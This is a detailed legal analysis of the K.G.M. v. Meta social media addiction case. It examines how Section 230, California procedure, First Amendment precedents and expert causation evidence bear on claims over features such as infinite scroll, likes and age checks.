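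Kuhl's other rulings showed that she was not looking for ways around the statute. In June 2024, she dismissed the school districts' suits in Los Angeles Superior Court, where the districts claimed that social media had made students disruptive and expensive to teach. She wrote that Section 230 had withdrawn ordinary legal remedies against "a favored class of publishers" and that judges could not twist the common law to fix "what Congress has decided to accept". She described her 2023 decision as allowing personal injury claims, but not recovery for publishing other people's content.

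### One valid theory carries the whole claim

In her 2023 ruling, Kuhl did not need to decide how Section 230 applied to every allegation. Under California procedure, a demurrer applies to a whole claim, so she had to let the entire negligence claim continue if any of the alleged facts would support it without treating the companies as publishers.

*PH II v. Superior Court* (1995) shows how strict the rule is. A client sued its lawyers for malpractice over several separate incidents. The lawyers challenged the part of the claim based on one incident, and even the client conceded that this part had no merit. The trial judge threw it out, but the appeals court reversed without considering the merits because the lawyers should have filed a motion to strike the allegation instead.

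Kuhl found that several theories in the 300-page complaint fell outside Section 230, so she did not have to decide whether each feature did. At the hearing, the companies suggested that she could dismiss just the allegations that treated them as publishers, such as those about posts promoting anorexia. She replied that they had cited no authority, and she knew of none, for the idea that Section 230 overrides "the most basic rules of California procedure".

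A similar rule applied at summary judgment. Under California's Code of Civil Procedure, a judge may rule on part of a case before trial only if the ruling completely disposes of a claim, a defense, a demand for damages or an issue of duty. In the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Smith v. TikTok Inc* (2025), the order that denied summary judgment in K.G.M.'s case, Kuhl used this rule to reject Meta's 20 requests for separate rulings and four from Google. Google wanted her to decide whether K.G.M. could sue over:

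- videos, comments and recommendations she found objectionable;
- the ability to receive comments and likes on her own videos;
- the curated feeds she used to find videos;
- the lack of stricter age restrictions on YouTube.

Several of these were good candidates for protection under Section 230. A claim over objectionable comments, for instance, closely resembles a claim over content. But Kuhl could not rule for Google on any of them individually, because the rest of the negligence claim would have remained. She then found that the claim as a whole could survive, since K.G.M. had testified that autoplay contributed to her addiction. An expert witness, Bagot, had also concluded that some of YouTube's features could cause harms like hers.

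This ordinary rule stops defendants from wearing down a plaintiff with dozens of motions that could not end the case. It also left the companies other ways to raise the defense, including the motion to strike that they filed in 2024 over other allegations. But the rule suits Section 230 poorly, because the statute may protect a company for one feature and not for another. The federal court sorted the features at the start, while California procedure delayed that sorting until the jury had the case.

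The companies' best objection is based on Section 230(e)(3), which provides that "no cause of action may be brought" under an inconsistent state law. That wording could mean that Congress wanted to protect companies from lawsuits as well as damages. If so, a state rule that sends a partly barred claim to trial would defeat that purpose.

The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals rejected that reading in *California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), decided on August 10, five months after K.G.M.'s verdict. Meta had tried to appeal Gonzalez Rogers's rulings before any trial in her court, arguing that a company forced to stand trial has already lost the benefit of Section 230. The three judges unanimously held that the statute is a defense to liability and does not confer immunity from suit. They reasoned that Congress says so explicitly when it wants to spare someone a trial, as it has in other statutes.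 They read the words about causes of action as an ordinary rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. The panel dismissed the appeal without deciding whether Gonzalez Rogers had applied Section 230 correctly.

The decision concerned the timing of federal appeals, so it does not directly approve what Kuhl did. But it makes it harder to argue that her use of California procedure conflicted with federal law.

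The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which defends free expression online, called the result of the Ninth Circuit's ruling "absurd" and contrary to Section 230's text and goals. Cope (2026), writing for the EFF in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, argued that Meta can afford to fight cases that Section 230 ultimately bars, but smaller services cannot and will have an incentive to take down users' speech instead.

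The concern is more serious in a court that cannot dismiss part of a claim. Suppose someone sues a small hobby forum on ten theories, nine of which Section 230 plainly bars. The forum may still have to hand over documents about all ten, and it may settle because a trial would ruin it. That is a good argument for changing the procedure, or for judges to grant motions to strike more readily, but a weak argument that the tenth theory is invalid.

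### Where other appeals courts have drawn the line

Most of the recent appeals concern recommendation algorithms. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and neighboring states, went furthest for plaintiffs in *Anderson v. TikTok* (August 2024). TikTok had recommended "Blackout Challenge" videos to a ten-year-old girl, who tried the challenge and unintentionally hanged herself. The court let her mother sue because it considered TikTok's algorithm the company's "own expressive activity", and Section 230 protects companies only from liability for information that others provide. Kuhl had struck similar allegations about the same challenge a month earlier.

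Other courts have treated recommendations as publishing. In *M.P. v. Meta* (February 2025), the daughter of a pastor murdered in the 2015 church shooting in Charleston, South Carolina, alleged that Facebook's algorithm had radicalized the gunman by feeding him racist material to hold his attention. The Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 barred her product liability and negligence claims. It compared arranging posts by algorithm to newspaper editors' decisions about where to place a story.

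In *Doe v. Grindr* (February 2025), a dating app had matched a minor with adult men who abused him. He argued that the app was defective because it matched children with nearby adults. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred the claim because Grindr could not suppress such matches without monitoring the information its users provided.

*Patterson v. Meta* (July 2025) is closer to K.G.M.'s case. It arose from the 2022 shooting at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, in which a gunman killed ten Black people. Survivors and victims' families alleged that several platforms had addicted him through their design and then radicalized him. A New York intermediate appeals court ruled 3–2 for the companies. The majority thought the harm depended on the racist material he had seen. The dissenters thought that using algorithms to keep a particular person on a platform was not an editorial decision.

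The most damaging decision for K.G.M. came a month after her verdict. In *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms*, Nelson (2026) wrote for three Ninth Circuit judges in a suit by two Rohingya women, members of a persecuted Muslim minority in Myanmar. Their suit sought at least $150 billion and alleged that Facebook had contributed to mass violence against the Rohingya. Like K.G.M., the women said they were suing over design. They alleged that Facebook boosted hateful posts because people engaged with them, and that likes, shares and comments acted as "social rewards" that encouraged users to post more hateful content.

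The court held on April 28, 2026 that Section 230 barred these claims. Nelson wrote that the encouragement from social rewards "ultimately depends on third-party engagement and content". He distinguished *Lemmon* because Snapchat's users had interacted with the speed filter directly, not through other people's content.

All these plaintiffs except Snapchat's users suffered because of something another person posted or did. The Rohingya women's injuries, for example, came from attackers who had allegedly read Facebook posts, not from the women's own use of Facebook. K.G.M. could accept all these decisions and still argue that her compulsive use and lost sleep did not depend on what any post contained. The two New York dissenters would probably have agreed with her, and the majority in *Patterson* did not have to consider a user suing over his own addiction.

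But the reasoning in *Doe 1* could apply to her claim over likes. A girl who keeps checking her phone for likes is waiting for something that other users supply. Kuhl had treated such rewards as part of the platforms' own design, but under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, they are difficult to separate from the people who give them.

The same three judges thought the law they were applying was wrong. Judge Marsha Berzon, joined by Judge William Fletcher, wrote that earlier cases had stretched the word "publisher" "past the point of recognition". She would limit the term to traditional decisions about whether to publish, withdraw or change something, and she urged the full court to reconsider its treatment of recommendations. Nelson agreed that the court had made Section 230 into an "all-purpose liability shield". He doubted that a product liability claim depends on treating a company as a publisher,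 but he also doubted that Facebook is a product. He preferred to wait for a case about a modern personalized algorithm, because the algorithm in the Rohingya suit dated from 2009.

Goldman, the law professor who has criticized Kuhl's rulings, also objected to these opinions in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*. He thought the facts sounded like a straightforward case for immunity. The plaintiffs asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, and Meta opposed the request, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*.

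The US Supreme Court has not resolved the disagreement. In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), it decided the case on other grounds without ruling on whether Section 230 protects recommendations. In 2025 it declined to review *Grindr* and two other Ninth Circuit decisions that had applied the statute. A future ruling could help either side. A decision like *Anderson* would allow claims over the recommendation of particular videos, which is more than K.G.M. needs, while a broad reading of "publisher" could defeat much of what she won.

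### Which parts of the California reasoning are most exposed

K.G.M.'s case is in state court, so the Ninth Circuit will not hear it. California's courts do not have to follow lower federal courts, even on a federal statute, although they usually take those courts' views seriously. They do have to follow California's Supreme Court. The companies can quote that court's phrase "blanket immunity" from *Barrett*, and the plaintiffs can quote the lead opinion in *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), which recognized that "not all legal duties owed by Internet intermediaries" treat them as publishers.

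Kuhl's reasoning is safest on beauty filters. *Lemmon* covers those claims almost exactly, and even Gonzalez Rogers allowed them.

Infinite scroll and autoplay are intermediate cases. Kuhl's 2023 reasoning holds up reasonably well for claims of lost sleep and compulsive use. It is much weaker for claims of harm from seeing too many hurtful posts, which her November 2025 order seemed to allow. Once a plaintiff says a feature hurt her by leading her to harmful content, her case begins to look like *Dyroff* or *Patterson*. An appeals court that wanted to uphold the verdict would do better to rely on the 2023 ruling.

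Claims based on likes and notifications are more vulnerable to the Section 230 defense. The Ninth Circuit has described notifications as a publisher's tool and has attributed social rewards such as likes to the users who give them. K.G.M.'s lawyers can still point to a notification's timing rather than its message. But deciding when readers receive something is also part of publishing, as the companies argued and Gonzalez Rogers accepted.

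Claims over age checks may be the most exposed to a Section 230 defense. In *Doe v. Facebook, Inc.* (2026), a woman sued Meta over sex trafficking on Instagram. On November 3, three Ninth Circuit judges held that Section 230 barred her claim that Meta should have verified users' ages and identities, because deciding who may open an account is part of deciding what to publish. They found that *Lemmon* did not help her because such checks are not independent of Meta's role as a publisher. The decision is unpublished, so in most circumstances it does not bind even other federal judges, but it follows *Grindr*, which is binding.

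The woman in that case wanted age and identity checks to protect her from other users, whereas K.G.M. says a proper check would have kept her, as a small child, away from features that were bad for her. Her argument doesn't depend on anyone's posts having harmed her. But the Ninth Circuit focused on what the check would require of Meta, which would be much the same in both cases.

The same decision could also count against K.G.M.'s failure-to-warn claim. The judges held that Meta had no duty to tell users about the "general possibility of harm" from people who might use Instagram to commit crimes. K.G.M., however, wanted a warning about what the app's own features could do to a child, which is closer to the mercury warning in *Lee*. But as the Ninth Circuit noted in August, Gonzalez Rogers had expressed "skepticism" about the failure-to-warn claims before her in federal court and had let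 them continue only "for now".

The recent decisions do not all favor the companies. In *Doe v. Facebook*, the Ninth Circuit allowed a claim over Instagram's inadequate tools for reporting trafficking, because Meta could improve the tools without monitoring posts. Kuhl had held in 2024 that Section 230 barred a similar claim about child sexual abuse material. On such claims, plaintiffs would now do better under the Ninth Circuit's approach than under hers.

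These differences between features matter more because the jury did not consider each feature separately. An appeals court might decide that Section 230 allows liability for infinite scroll and beauty filters but not for age checks or likes. The court could not tell from the verdict form which of these features had persuaded the jurors.

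## The First Amendment defense

Meta and YouTube also have a First Amendment defense, which they would keep even if Congress repealed Section 230. They argue that selecting and arranging speech is itself speech, so a jury cannot hold them liable for how they do it. In 2023 the companies asked Kuhl to view them as "publishers of material alleged to have harmed those exposed to it". Meta also argued in K.G.M.'s case that her claims would "force Meta to alter the ways in which it curates and organizes content", according to the Los Angeles County Superior Court (2025).

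Although the verdict does not order Meta to change anything, one user has won $6 million and thousands more have cases pending, so the companies have a strong reason to redesign their feeds. If they do, users might see fewer lawful posts, or see them in a different order.

### Paper and poems

In the Los Angeles Superior Court's October 2023 ruling, Kuhl first answered the defense with a comparison from *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, the case about the mushroom guide. In *Winter*, the Ninth Circuit observed that a book of Shakespeare's sonnets has two parts, "the material and print" and the ideas they express. Kuhl likened the platforms' design features to the physical book and the posts to the poems. A child who loses sleep because a feed never ends may have no complaint about any post in it, just as a reader who cuts her hand on a badly made binding has no complaint about the poems.

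This comparison is awkward for Kuhl, who had just held that the platforms are not products. *Winter* kept only a book's ideas out of product law, so if infinite scroll resembles paper and ink, it would seem to be a product. Kuhl could reply that she was only separating speech from everything else, and that many things, such as haircuts, are neither speech nor products.

The more serious difficulty is that the First Amendment plainly protects how a publication arranges its content. Newspaper editors decide which story leads, how big the headline is and what goes on page 20, and these choices are distinct from both the physical paper and the reporters' sentences. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the US Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had attacked. The Court protected editorial choices, including decisions about "the size and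 content of the paper". Meta could argue that deciding whether and where a feed ends is a decision about size.

Kuhl accepted that the First Amendment generally protects publishers who organize and compile information when that information harms someone. But she said the companies had found no case in which the harm came from how a publisher delivered its material rather than from the material itself. Her point is fair but not decisive, because print publishers had few ways to harm anyone through delivery. A newspaper could not add pages as the reader turned them, for example. The lack of precedent therefore gives little guidance on how a court should treat a publisher whose method of delivery can cause harm.

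The newspaper comparison works better when applied to one feature at a time. Making users press a button to continue after every 50 posts would not change the posts or their ranking, so the button seems like part of the paper a newspaper is printed on. Ranking a post first instead of fiftieth resembles choosing what goes on the front page. A count of likes is content in the ordinary sense because it is information about the post.

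A notification's message is speech, but its timing seems closer to product design. Even so, Judge Gonzalez Rogers held in 2023 that the First Amendment barred claims over when a platform tells users about awards it gives them.

### Songs, films and a radio contest

The companies relied heavily on cases in which people had sued over entertainment, such as *McCollum v. CBS*, a suit over song lyrics and a suicide. In *Olivia N. v. NBC* (1981), a girl could not recover damages from the network after attackers copied a sexual assault from one of its films. Kuhl had to decide whether features such as endless scroll are expression at all. She thought the entertainment cases did not settle that question, because nobody had doubted that a song or a film is expression and the judges only had to decide whether an exception to its protection applied.

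*Bill v. Superior Court* (1982) was closer to the claims against Meta and YouTube. The plaintiff was shot outside a theater showing a violent film and sued the filmmakers for failing to warn that it would attract armed and violent people. The plaintiff claimed the suit was not about the film's content, but the court was unconvinced because the content was what would attract them. The court feared that a duty to warn would have "a chilling effect" on the choice of film subjects, but it declined to decide the case on the First Amendment alone. It found that the filmmakers owed no duty under ordinary injury law, and noted that nobody had accused them of doing anything else that raised the risk of violence for commercial gain.

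Kuhl relied on that remark because the young people in her case accused the companies of something else. She added that the companies had not explained how changing a design feature would chill anyone's speech.

In *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, accepts that a platform should be liable for a feature that is dangerous in itself, as Snapchat's speed filter allegedly was. But it argues that if companies are liable whenever a recommendation exposes someone to harmful material, they will recommend less and remove more borderline posts. It warns that "design defect" could become "a side door for regulating online speech." The argument is persuasive about recommendations but less so about infinite scroll, because adding a stopping point gives Meta no reason to remove a controversial post.

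Kuhl largely accepted the argument about recommendations when she discussed a suit in which a family alleged that Netflix's recommendation system had pushed a show about suicide on vulnerable children. A federal court dismissed that claim in 2022 because the alleged harm came from the show itself. Kuhl agreed that the same reasoning would defeat any claim that a platform had directed a child to harmful posts. Her First Amendment ruling therefore helps K.G.M. only to the extent that the platforms' features harmed her independently of the content she saw.

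*Weirum v. RKO General*, the radio contest case, was the opposing precedent. Two teenagers racing for the prize forced another driver off the road and killed him. (Kuhl's ruling mistakenly describes the dead man as a listener.) California's Supreme Court rejected the station's First Amendment defense, saying that the Constitution does not excuse physical injury "merely because achieved by word, rather than act".

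The contest in *Weirum* most resembles features that prompt a child to do something, such as a notification to return to the app or a Snapchat streak that she loses if she skips a day. Infinite scroll has no such prompt, which makes it less like the contest but also less like speech. The danger in *Weirum* was also physical and immediate, whereas K.G.M.'s injuries developed over years. The case establishes that using words does not excuse dangerous conduct, but it does not establish that presenting posts is conduct.

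### Mail that the householder does not want

Kuhl next argued that even if some speech was involved, the companies had no right to impose it on children. In *Rowan v. US Post Office Department* (1970), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let people stop a company from mailing them advertisements they considered sexually provocative. The justices held unanimously that a mailer's right to communicate "stops at the outer boundary of every person's domain".

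Kuhl reasoned that the plaintiffs would be in a similar position if they could prove that the platforms had sent them videos and notifications at all hours and that, once addicted, they could not control what reached them. In that case, making the companies pay would in her view be constitutional "even if less content is delivered as a result".

This is the weakest part of her answer. The householder in *Rowan* had objected to the mail, while K.G.M. opened Instagram herself and testified that she liked what she saw. The law usually expects people to avoid speech they dislike. In *Erznoznik v. Jacksonville* (1975), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on showing nudity on drive-in movie screens visible from the street, because passers-by could look away. A court could treat K.G.M. as unable to look away only if it first accepted that the features had addicted her, which was the main fact in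 dispute.

*Rowan* applies better to K.G.M.'s mother, who had allegedly tried to keep her off social media, because Congress intended the law upheld in that case partly to protect children at home. But that law required a mailer to stop only after the Post Office passed on the householder's objection, whereas a company facing a negligence suit may learn years later that it should have stopped.

### *Moody v. NetChoice*

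In July 2024, less than nine months after Kuhl's first ruling, the Supreme Court gave the companies' defense much stronger support. *Moody v. NetChoice* concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms could remove or demote posts. The justices sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But the majority also explained why the First Amendment protects content moderation, meaning platforms' decisions about which posts to remove, label or demote. It said that platforms make "expressive choices" when they decide "how the display will be ordered and organized". NetChoice (2024), a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, quoted this passage in a later complaint.

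Infinite scroll is a way of organizing a display, so these words help Meta. But the majority said in footnote 5 that it was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online", giving people what they seem to want without applying any independent standards for content. Justice Amy Coney Barrett similarly suggested in a separate opinion that an algorithm may not be carrying out any person's editorial judgment if it simply shows users whatever it predicts they will like.

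Kuhl considered *Moody* on January 8, 2025, and kept her earlier view. In a passage she repeated in K.G.M.'s case that November, she wrote that endless scroll "cannot be analogized to how a publisher chooses to make a compilation", because it affects how young people interact with a platform regardless of what they are viewing. As with Section 230, she left the dispute over what had harmed K.G.M. to the jury.

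Kuhl's reasoning does not depend on the footnote, which helps K.G.M. Even if a higher court decides that ranking posts is always expression, her reasoning could still apply to a feature that does not rank anything.

But what caused the harm does not settle whether the feature is speech. A novelist who ends every chapter on a cliffhanger may keep readers awake whatever the book is about, and the cliffhangers are still part of the novelist's expression. A better distinction is that a cliffhanger consists of the author's words, whereas infinite scroll adds nothing to the posts and works the same way for all of them. That distinction supports Kuhl's result for infinite scroll, but not for likes or recommendations.

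Jurors can decide what hurt K.G.M., but judges decide whether the First Amendment protects a design feature. In free speech cases, appeals courts also often re-examine the crucial facts themselves.

### California's law on addictive feeds

Federal judges have considered *Moody*'s footnote in a dispute over California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976), passed in 2024. The law prohibits platforms from giving users they know to be minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The term covers feeds that choose or rank other users' posts based on information about the viewer. A feed of accounts that a child has asked to see is still legal. Platforms must also let parents limit the time their child spends on an addictive feed, with a default of one hour a day.

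The statute therefore regulates personalized ranking, which is harder for K.G.M. to attack than infinite scroll. If a state may restrict personalized ranking without violating the First Amendment, it can presumably also require feeds to have stopping points.

NetChoice challenged the law before it took effect. In December 2024, Judge Edward Davila of the federal court in San Jose refused to block the rules on feeds but blocked the limits on notifications during certain hours. Soon afterward, the Ninth Circuit suspended the whole law for NetChoice's members during the appeal, as Courthouse News reported.

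The Ninth Circuit decided the appeal mostly in California's favor on September 9, 2025. It held that some personalized feeds may be expressive, but that courts need facts about each one to decide (Ninth Circuit, 2025). A feed might express the platform's own message, only reflect users' preferences back to them, or fall somewhere in between. NetChoice's general challenge failed because it had not shown that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweighed the valid ones.

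When Davila first adopted this approach, law professor Eric Goldman objected on his blog that the judge had used one "hedged line" in *Moody* to reach a conclusion that conflicted with the rest of the opinion. He thought NetChoice should not have lost because it could not rule out a hypothetical feed that responds only to users' behavior. His complaint was reasonable for a case with little evidence, but it is less persuasive when applied to what happened next.

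### A mirror or a message?

Meta, Google and TikTok sued separately, and each described how its feed works. Judge Davila of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California denied them preliminary injunctions on August 5, 2026, in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*. He found that each company first applies written rules, such as Meta's rules against hate speech, to remove or demote posts. Its software then predicts how a particular user will respond to the remaining posts. Meta's models estimate the probability that the user will like a post, comment on it or watch a video to the end, and combine these estimates into a single score for ranking.

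Davila accepted that the first stage is expressive, because a company that bans hate speech is saying that hate speech is bad. He did not think the second stage expresses anything. The companies said that their feeds convey a message along the lines of "we think you will find this interesting". Davila replied that they never decide what "this" is, because the user's own history determines it. He called the feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". For example, YouTube shows cat videos to someone whose history suggests an interest in them, whatever its executives think of cats.

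His distinction explains why *Tornillo* protects a newspaper but might not protect a personalized feed. The law in *Tornillo* required the *Miami Herald* to print a candidate's reply that its editor did not want to print. SB 976 does not force Meta to carry any post it dislikes or stop it from removing one. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which supports SB 976, argued in a brief that the algorithms are "designed to evaluate users, not messages".

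Even so, the comparison to a mirror is debatable. A bookseller who remembers what a customer bought and hands her another crime novel is recommending it, even if he has no opinion about crime novels. Engineers also choose the software's goal, which for YouTube is supposedly long-term satisfaction. Davila held that choosing such a goal is not expressive in itself. But he also quoted a Supreme Court case about a parade, which said that protection does not require "a narrow, succinctly articulable message". That makes it harder to deny a feed protection because its message is vague.

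The footnote in *Moody* is also limited to algorithms that respond *solely* to users, while the feeds Davila was considering combine users' behavior with the companies' own rules. A company's decision to demote a post takes effect only when the feed ranks it. Davila avoided this problem by examining the personalization stage separately, but an appeals court could reasonably insist on judging the finished feed.

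California's own example shows how difficult it is to keep content out of the argument. At a hearing in June, the state described a girl who passed out after her feed showed her a video of the "blackout challenge" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). Her injury came from what the video showed, so the example supports California's concern about children's safety, but not the idea that a law about feeds has nothing to do with the speech in them.

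Davila's view also creates a problem for plaintiffs. If a feed is only a mirror, they cannot argue that it is the company's own expression, as the mother did to get around Section 230 in *Anderson v. TikTok*. The companies describe a feed as other people's speech under Section 230 and as their own under the First Amendment. These positions are compatible, because a newspaper that prints a reader's letter publishes someone else's words and also makes its own judgment that they are worth printing. K.G.M. avoids the plaintiffs' problem to the extent that her claim concerns features that express nothing and would work with any posts.

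### The young people who want the feed

Users also have free speech rights at stake. Kuhl quoted *McCollum* for the principle that the First Amendment protects the recipients of speech as well as its source. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Wikimedia Foundation have raised teenagers' rights in the companies' current appeal over SB 976. Mackey (2026) writes for the EFF in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights* that the law "frustrates young people's ability to use the internet to its full potential", because they need a parent's permission to see posts that a platform recommends.

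This objection is stronger against the statute than against the verdict. Under SB 976, a teenager who wants recommendations loses them if her parents refuse consent, even if she has never used an app compulsively. K.G.M.'s verdict does not directly remove any feature, but a company worried about the next verdict might turn one off for every minor. A lonely teenager in a small town could then lose a useful way to find people like herself. Losing infinite scroll would matter little, since she could press a button and keep reading.

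The courts have not decided whether California can permanently enforce its rules on feeds. On August 21, Davila refused to suspend the rules during the appeal, finding that the companies had not shown irreparable harm, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). The companies then asked the Ninth Circuit to step in, and Meta said it would otherwise have to "fundamentally transform its services", according to MediaPost's *Platforms Petition Court To Block Kids Recommendation Restrictions* (2026). MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) reported that the state filed its defense of the law in early October. A requirement that platforms assess whether users are minors is due to take effect in January 2027.

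California has passed a broader law, AB 1709, which prohibits platforms from using addictive feeds and other addictive features on minors. Meta, Google and TikTok sued over it on November 4, again on First Amendment grounds. EPIC's *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge* says that the suits mostly repeat arguments that Davila rejected in August. But because AB 1709 covers features besides feeds, the new cases may resemble K.G.M.'s complaint more closely.

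### Do video games change the answer?

The companies' allies often cite *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. The Court said that states may protect children from harm but have no "free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed". On the first pages of its suit against SB 976, NetChoice (2024) quoted *Brown* for the rule that minors have significant First Amendment rights.

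Two parts of *Brown* make K.G.M.'s case harder. The Court treated a player's interaction with the virtual world as one of the ways a game communicates, so a product does not lose First Amendment protection merely because it is designed to absorb a child. The Court was also unpersuaded by studies that linked violent games to aggression without proving that the games caused it. The companies have made similar criticisms of research on social media.

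Still, the law in *Brown* singled out games for their violence, while negligence law applies regardless of subject. A game's interaction is also part of the work its designers created, but autoplay works the same way whether the next video is a violent cartoon or a piano lesson. *Brown* would be a much stronger precedent against a verdict based on Instagram showing K.G.M. upsetting posts. It might also protect a game designer whose levels are hard to stop playing, which is one reason to be cautious about extending Kuhl's reasoning beyond features built around other people's content.

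### If the features are speech

K.G.M. would not automatically lose if an appeals court decided that the features are expression. The court would then have to decide how strong a justification the state needs for making the companies pay. A law that targets speech because of its content faces strict scrutiny, which requires it to serve a compelling interest in the least restrictive way. Few laws survive this test. A law that is neutral about content usually faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires it to serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary and to leave people other ways to communicate.

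Kuhl cited an example of the second kind, *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), in which the Supreme Court let New York City control the volume at concerts in Central Park. The city's rule applied regardless of what the bands sang. Liability for infinite scroll would be similar if the complaint is about how much a child sees in one sitting, whatever the content.

The SB 976 litigation shows how much the choice of test matters. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit applied intermediate scrutiny to a rule that makes minors' accounts private by default, and let it stand. The court considered a rule that hides like counts by default to be content-based, so it applied strict scrutiny and blocked that rule. According to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation*, California had the less restrictive option of encouraging websites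 to offer voluntary filters.

The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, also applied the more lenient test, intermediate scrutiny, in November 2025. It agreed that a Florida law restricting minors' access to platforms with "addictive" features probably implicates the First Amendment, but it let the state enforce the law. *Too Many Courts Are Letting States Take Wrecking Balls to the Internet* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, calls this "a rough ruling for free speech". The ruling is encouraging for K.G.M. because it suggests that the verdict could survive even if her argument about paper and poems fails.

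Negligence law is content-neutral on its face, so intermediate scrutiny seems appropriate for most of her claim, but not for the part about likes. If a girl is hurt by seeing that only three people liked her photograph, her injury comes from the information displayed, and the Ninth Circuit's ruling suggests that liability for displaying it would face strict scrutiny.

Neither test fits a jury verdict well. Judges can read a statute and consider whether a narrower one would do. The jurors in K.G.M.'s case decided whether Meta and YouTube had been careless, but nobody asked them whether a lesser precaution would have protected her while restricting less speech. A negligence verdict also gives a company less guidance than a statute, since it does not specify how many posts a feed may show before it stops. But it lets the company choose its own precautions, including ones that restrict very little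 of its users' speech.

The failure-to-warn claim raises a separate problem because it would penalize the companies for staying silent. Courts are fairly tolerant of rules that require businesses to disclose accurate, uncontroversial facts about what they sell. A notice that a feed has no end would easily meet that standard, but a warning that endless scrolling can damage a child's mental health would meet it only if the evidence for it is good enough, and the companies dispute that evidence.

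## The evidence that design caused the harm

Judge Kuhl left the jury to decide whether the platforms' own features had harmed K.G.M. Her lawyers had to prove both general causation, that such features can cause depression, anxiety or compulsive use in young people, and specific causation, that they had contributed to K.G.M.'s problems. A study of thousands of children may show that heavy use is harmful without showing why K.G.M. became depressed. Her therapist's notes may help explain that, but they are little evidence of what causes depression in other young people.

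The substantial factor test made specific causation easier to prove than it sounds. Malay Mail (2026) reported that K.G.M.'s lawyers had to show that the platforms' design or operation was a substantial factor in "causing or worsening" her mental health problems. In Bloomberg's *Meta, Google Pivot in Addiction Trial to Accuser's History* (2026), a Meta spokesperson said the jury's only task was to decide whether her struggles "would have existed without Instagram". That is close to the law, because in California conduct usually isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. But if a girl would have been mildly depressed without Instagram and became severely depressed with it, the harm is not the same.

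### The September 2025 expert ruling

The plaintiffs in the California coordinated proceeding relied on 11 experts for general causation, and the companies asked Judge Kuhl to exclude all of them. According to Bloomberg's *Social Media Judge Eyes Users’ Authority to Testify on Distress*, the companies' lawyers indicated that excluding the experts could end the cases of hundreds of plaintiffs.

Kuhl applied *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), which requires a California judge to keep out expert opinion that is speculative, that rests on material no expert could reasonably rely on, or that the expert's material does not support. The judge checks only whether the experts reasoned as carefully as people in their field normally do, and does not decide which side's scientists are right.

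The Los Angeles Superior Court ruling relies heavily on *Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024), in which a railway worker's son blamed diesel exhaust for his father's lymphoma. The trial judge had excluded the son's experts because no study had found that diesel exhaust causes that cancer. The appeals court reversed, holding that experts may draw a conclusion from a body of evidence even if no single study states it, and that the first victims of a new hazard should not be denied a trial because the research is unfinished. The companies preferred *Onglyza Product Cases* (2023), in which the judge had excluded an expert who relied on one trial's unexpected result to conclude that a diabetes drug caused heart failure. The social media experts had reviewed far more research than that, so *Garner* was the closer precedent.

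Kuhl allowed 10 of the 11 to testify. She excluded Lotte Rubaek, a Danish psychologist who treats young people who harm themselves and had sat on an expert panel for Meta. Rubaek had not systematically reviewed the research, and her lawyers could not identify a method for drawing conclusions about notifications or filters from her work with patients. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety engineer, could testify that particular features encourage excessive use, but not that they cause mental illness. Mekelburg reported that Kuhl also barred the experts from discussing the companies' intentions.

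Several experts used the Bradford Hill criteria, nine considerations that epidemiologists use to judge whether a correlation reflects a cause. They include how strong the correlation is, whether the exposure came before the harm, and whether more exposure brings more harm. The companies complained that one expert had not done such an analysis since graduate school, and that another, the psychologist Jean Twenge, had learned of the method from a blog post by a fellow expert in the litigation. Kuhl rightly treated these complaints as questions for cross-examination.

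### Studies that did not hold content constant

The companies' main objection was that the experts could not separate the effect of the features from the effect of the content. At a deposition, their lawyers asked Kara Bagot, a psychiatrist who specializes in adolescent addiction, whether she knew of any study in which two groups saw the same content with different features. "I can't name any offhand," she answered, explaining that content and features are "sort of intertwined".

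An experiment might give one group of teenagers infinite scroll and another the same posts divided into pages. The companies are well placed to run it because they control the software. Outside researchers mostly have to observe people using the apps as they are.

Kuhl answered that the companies were repeating an argument she had already rejected, that Section 230 bars any claim that would not exist without other people's posts. She added that an expert on general causation only has to say that design can cause harm, and does not have to rule out content as a cause. Separating the effects of design from those of content in K.G.M.'s case was, she said, up to the jury. She conceded that this "may not be an easy task", but compared it to deciding how much of a fired employee's depression came from losing her job and how much from her divorce.

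She also said that many of the studies had found harm without looking at any particular type of content. She thought this "tends to suggest that the harms are content neutral" and so come from features the platforms share.

A study that ignores what teenagers watched is weak evidence that design, rather than content, caused the harm, because it mixes all the content together instead of holding it constant. Harm that appears across many platforms and kinds of posts suggests a common cause. That cause could be infinite scroll, but it could also be something else the platforms share, such as flattering photographs of other people.

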